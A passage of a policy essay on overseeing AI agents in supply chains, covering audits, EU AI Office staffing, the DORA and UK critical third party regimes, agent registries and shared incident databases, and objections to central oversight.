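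In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, describes a Shared Responsibility Model that a taskforce of authorities and industry produced for AI in British finance. It sets an agreed baseline for dividing security risks between AI service providers and financial firms.

Dividing responsibility by layer is a sensible starting point for security, where many tasks belong to an identifiable layer. It works less well for an agent's behaviour, which depends on several companies' choices at once. A scheme could assign each choice to a company and still leave nobody responsible for how the choices combine.

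### An auditor with access to every party

*The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes how auditing could work along the chain. Companies near the start would supply documentation, test results and safety guarantees, which companies further along would rely on in their contracts. Independent auditors would check these claims at different points. In Percy and d'Avila Garcez's view, this makes accountability "composable", with each layer accountable for its own contribution.

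Interaction risks undermine that assumption. An auditor could truthfully approve every part of the invoice agent separately and still miss the fraud risk. But Percy and d'Avila Garcez think licensing suppliers, certifying models, independent safety bodies and incident reporting should play a larger part than audits of companies that merely use a model. Their article is a conceptual review and doesn't measure how well any of these work.

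A full audit would also be too expensive for most single workflows. Suppose it costs €40,000. The wholesaler expects to lose €12,000 a year to this type of fraud without extra checks, so it would not buy one. If the integrator sells the same agent to 100 customers, the cost falls to a reasonable €400 each. But the audit would then cover only the standard product, and each customer would still have to test its own limits and data.

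Getting access is also difficult, because the data service has no obvious reason to admit an auditor working for its customer's customer. Even METR, which OpenAI invited to study the July intrusion, didn't have a complete view. Whoever pays the auditor may also influence it. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. It had approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the companies, which would make the auditor more independent but wouldn't reduce the cost.

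### Pooling information in the EU AI Office

As a starting point, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the information authorities already collect under the AI Act be pooled in the AI Office or another central body. They argue that when agents from different companies interact, effective governance needs information that no single company can obtain.

The AI Office receives safety frameworks and reports from the providers of the most powerful models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems and receive serious-incident reports about them. The July amendment moved supervision to the AI Office when one company makes both the model and the system, although responsibility was already least divided in those cases. Supervision remains split for the CV-ranking tool, whose maker relies on another company's model.

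Pooling would let someone compare a national authority's reports about a CV-ranking tool with the model provider's own test results. It would not help with the invoice agent, because the Act requires no reports about it. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that a system's provider must investigate a serious incident but has no specific duty to report the results, so many of the pooled incidents could lack an explanation.

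The AI Office may not have enough people to use the information it receives. It reportedly employed 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, across six units, including ones for robotics and "AI for Societal Good". METR employed 30 people to evaluate a much narrower set of risks. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 staff in the safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. These figures are a year old, and the comparison with METR is rough, because the AI Office can require companies to hand over information while METR mostly depends on their agreement.

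| Employer | Base pay for senior technical staff, in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000–422,000, with some roles above 724,000 |

Raising the pay of 100 technical staff from the middle of the AI Office's range to the middle of the British institute's would cost about $7 million a year, and matching METR's pay would cost about $19 million. Both sums are small for the European Union. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe the Commission's rigid employment rules and slow recruitment, and these may be harder to change than the budget. They add that it is unclear where the office would get the computing power to test advanced models itself.

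The UK has no equivalent body with legal powers over models. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed what is missing, including statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

### Many deployers, few models

A well-run chain can still be part of a larger problem if thousands of others depend on the same model. Reed and colleagues distinguish two versions of this risk. If many firms' agents rely on similar models and data, they may make the same decision at once, such as selling the same shares, without any agreement between them. If many firms depend on a few cloud and model providers, one failure can stop them all.

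The best figures come from finance. Wraight (2026) reports on the latest survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

| Survey result | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that come from third parties | 17% in 2022; 33% in 2024 | 39% |
| The same, among systems that matter most to the firm | 35% in 2024 | 53% |
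| Respondents with deep knowledge of their own AI systems | – | 77% |
| Respondents with deep knowledge of third-party AI systems | – | 24% |

In the same survey, 81% of respondents relied on contracts and vendor assurance for third-party systems. About 40% rated their dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within three years.

These percentages don't show how many firms use the same model. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) came closer. It found that the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the model providers that firms reported, and the top three cloud providers for 73% of the cloud providers. Both surveys cover AI of every kind, so they provide little information about agents. Breeden wrote in April that financial firms had not yet adopted agents or generative AI in a way that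 would threaten the whole system, but that the risk could grow rapidly.

### DORA and the UK's critical third parties

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers that also lists important subcontractors. European supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers the financial system could not easily do without, and one supervisor becomes the lead overseer for each. The lead overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms suspend their use of the supplier.

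The registers are probably the closest thing to a map of many chains at once. The supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, according to Katten Muchin Rosenman's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*. The list had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury (2024) said it expected to designate only a small number, and that it could act without a recommendation from the regulators. A designated company must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with severe scenarios, rehearse its response to incidents and promptly tell regulators and customers about major ones.

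The UK's first critical third party designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

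So the Treasury has designated companies that also sell AI, but none whose main business is AI models. Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and Reed and colleagues expected it to do so. The Treasury has now designated the cloud providers, but only for the services that matter to the whole system.

Designating OpenAI or Anthropic would also achieve less than it might seem, because the regime is about resilience, which broadly means keeping the service running and recovering quickly when it stops. A model that was always available could do very well in a resilience review even if it never flagged a changed account number.

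The committee also wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. The Bank agreed these would be valuable but did not promise a separate one. Breeden's letter describes scenario analysis that will feed into the Bank's ordinary stress tests, AI scenarios for cyber and operational tests, and simulations of whether AI traders might move as a herd. So as of April, the test the committee asked for hadn't taken place. Wraight's late-November summary of what regulators have done about third-party AI mentions only the critical third parties regime, which is weak evidence that the test still hasn't happened.

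### Bringing developers and integrators into sector regulation

Reed and colleagues propose applying this approach in other regulated sectors and describe two ways regulators could extend their oversight to a regulated firm's suppliers.

Regulators can influence suppliers through their customers' contracts. The FCA's outsourcing rules already require financial firms to make sure a service provider discloses any development that could materially affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. Cloud companies responded by writing special terms for financial customers. A single bank might not have obtained those terms alone, but every bank had to ask for them. Regulators could at least publish guidance on what firms should ask AI suppliers for. The guidance wouldn't bind suppliers, but it would make a refusal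 harder to defend.

The more direct route is to regulate the suppliers themselves, as the critical third parties regime does. Reed and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. Most large model providers are foreign, and their governments may object. A regulator may lack the expertise to combine reports from hundreds of firms and their suppliers. And if every country and sector extends its rules to the same few companies, the rules will overlap and sometimes conflict. Reed and colleagues expect this overlap to be manageable in finance, where regulators already coordinate internationally, but much harder to manage for online content. Even within the UK, the DRCF notes in its paper on agents that a single retail assistant could concern all four of its member regulators.

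To address the lack of expertise, they suggest that regulation might require the AI providers to do the analysis. This is practical, since the providers employ most of the experts, but it resembles the FAA's practice of letting Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft. Someone outside the provider would need to be able to check the work.

They also want supervisors to monitor systems while they run, with access to live logs and possibly the authority to suspend a system. This would need automation, and they cite the Mills Review's recommendation that the FCA develop its own AI agents for supervision. If those agents ran on the same models as the firms they supervised, they might miss the same mistakes. The review also asked the FCA to examine whether general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under financial regulation when people use them for decisions about money, according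 to The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026).

None of this would help the wholesaler much, because no sector regulator supervises how wholesalers pay their bills.

### Agent registries and shared incident databases

A registry lists which agents exist, who is responsible for each and what each depends on. If somebody discovered that one version of a model rarely flags changed account numbers, they could use the registry to find whom to warn. The AI Act creates a limited registry by requiring providers to enter high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them. Listing products, with the model version and a contact for each, would be manageable, but listing every running copy of every agent would not. The product list would not include the wholesaler's €10,000 limit.

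One reason for a shared incident database is that pooled reports can reveal a problem that individual companies can't detect from their own. Suppose each of 200 wholesalers averages one suspicious payment a month, and a model update doubles the rate. A wholesaler that sees two in a month can't conclude anything, because it would see two or more about a quarter of the time anyway. Ten wholesalers that combined their figures would see about 20 instead of 10, and chance alone would produce that many in only about one month in 300. All 200 together would see about 400 instead of 200, an increase that would be obvious without a statistical test.

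This assumes that the payments are independent and that the normal rate is steady, though real rates vary with the seasons. Still, it suggests that a trade association or an integrator with a few dozen customers could detect a shared fault without waiting for a national system. Existing public databases can't do this because they don't count the jobs that went well.

Aviation again has a useful precedent. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, controllers and others for the FAA, and it removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA is a good choice to run the system because it has no power to punish anyone. A similar system for AI agents could accept reports from deployers and integrators and notify everyone affected of the model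 version, the type of failure and the approximate loss.

### The case against central oversight

The most obvious objection is cost. If 50,000 businesses each spent two days a year reporting on their agents, at €400 a day, they would spend €40 million, not counting the cost of official review. A narrower system would be far cheaper. If only the 2% that suffered a loss had to complete a ten-minute form, they would spend about 170 hours in total on 1,000 forms. This system would not record near misses or failures that nobody recognised, but it would be enough for the kind of counting described above. More detailed oversight makes sense for banks and hospitals, where one failure could do much more damage.

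Companies would also worry about confidentiality, and not only because of trade secrets. Reed and colleagues point out that monitoring required by one regulator could produce evidence of bias that also reveals breaches of several other laws. A company that expected this might report less. Protection like NASA's would reduce that fear, but somebody harmed by an agent may need the same evidence to win a claim. The aviation rule is a reasonable compromise because it withdraws protection after an accident.

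A central store of known weaknesses would be very attractive to attackers. In January 2024 hackers got into a system where the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken anything, but it warned the plants that data might have been stolen. If a specialist agency can't guarantee the safety of such a store, a new AI body probably can't either. But the new body could hold only incident counts and model versions, which would be of little use to a fraudster, and leave the full traces with the companies until an investigator needed a particular one.

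The hardest objection to answer is that overseeing suppliers could weaken companies' own incentives to check them. A bank may treat a supplier's designation as a seal of approval and check less carefully, and the large share of firms that already rely on vendors' assurances suggests that many would be willing to. The FCA says that designation is not the same as authorisation, and that firms remain responsible for due diligence and contingency plans. Airlines likewise remain responsible for their aircraft even though the FAA inspects them, but ValuJet still did not supervise its contractor. A regulator would therefore have to check periodically that firms had tested their own workflows, and penalise those that had not, even if nothing had gone wrong.
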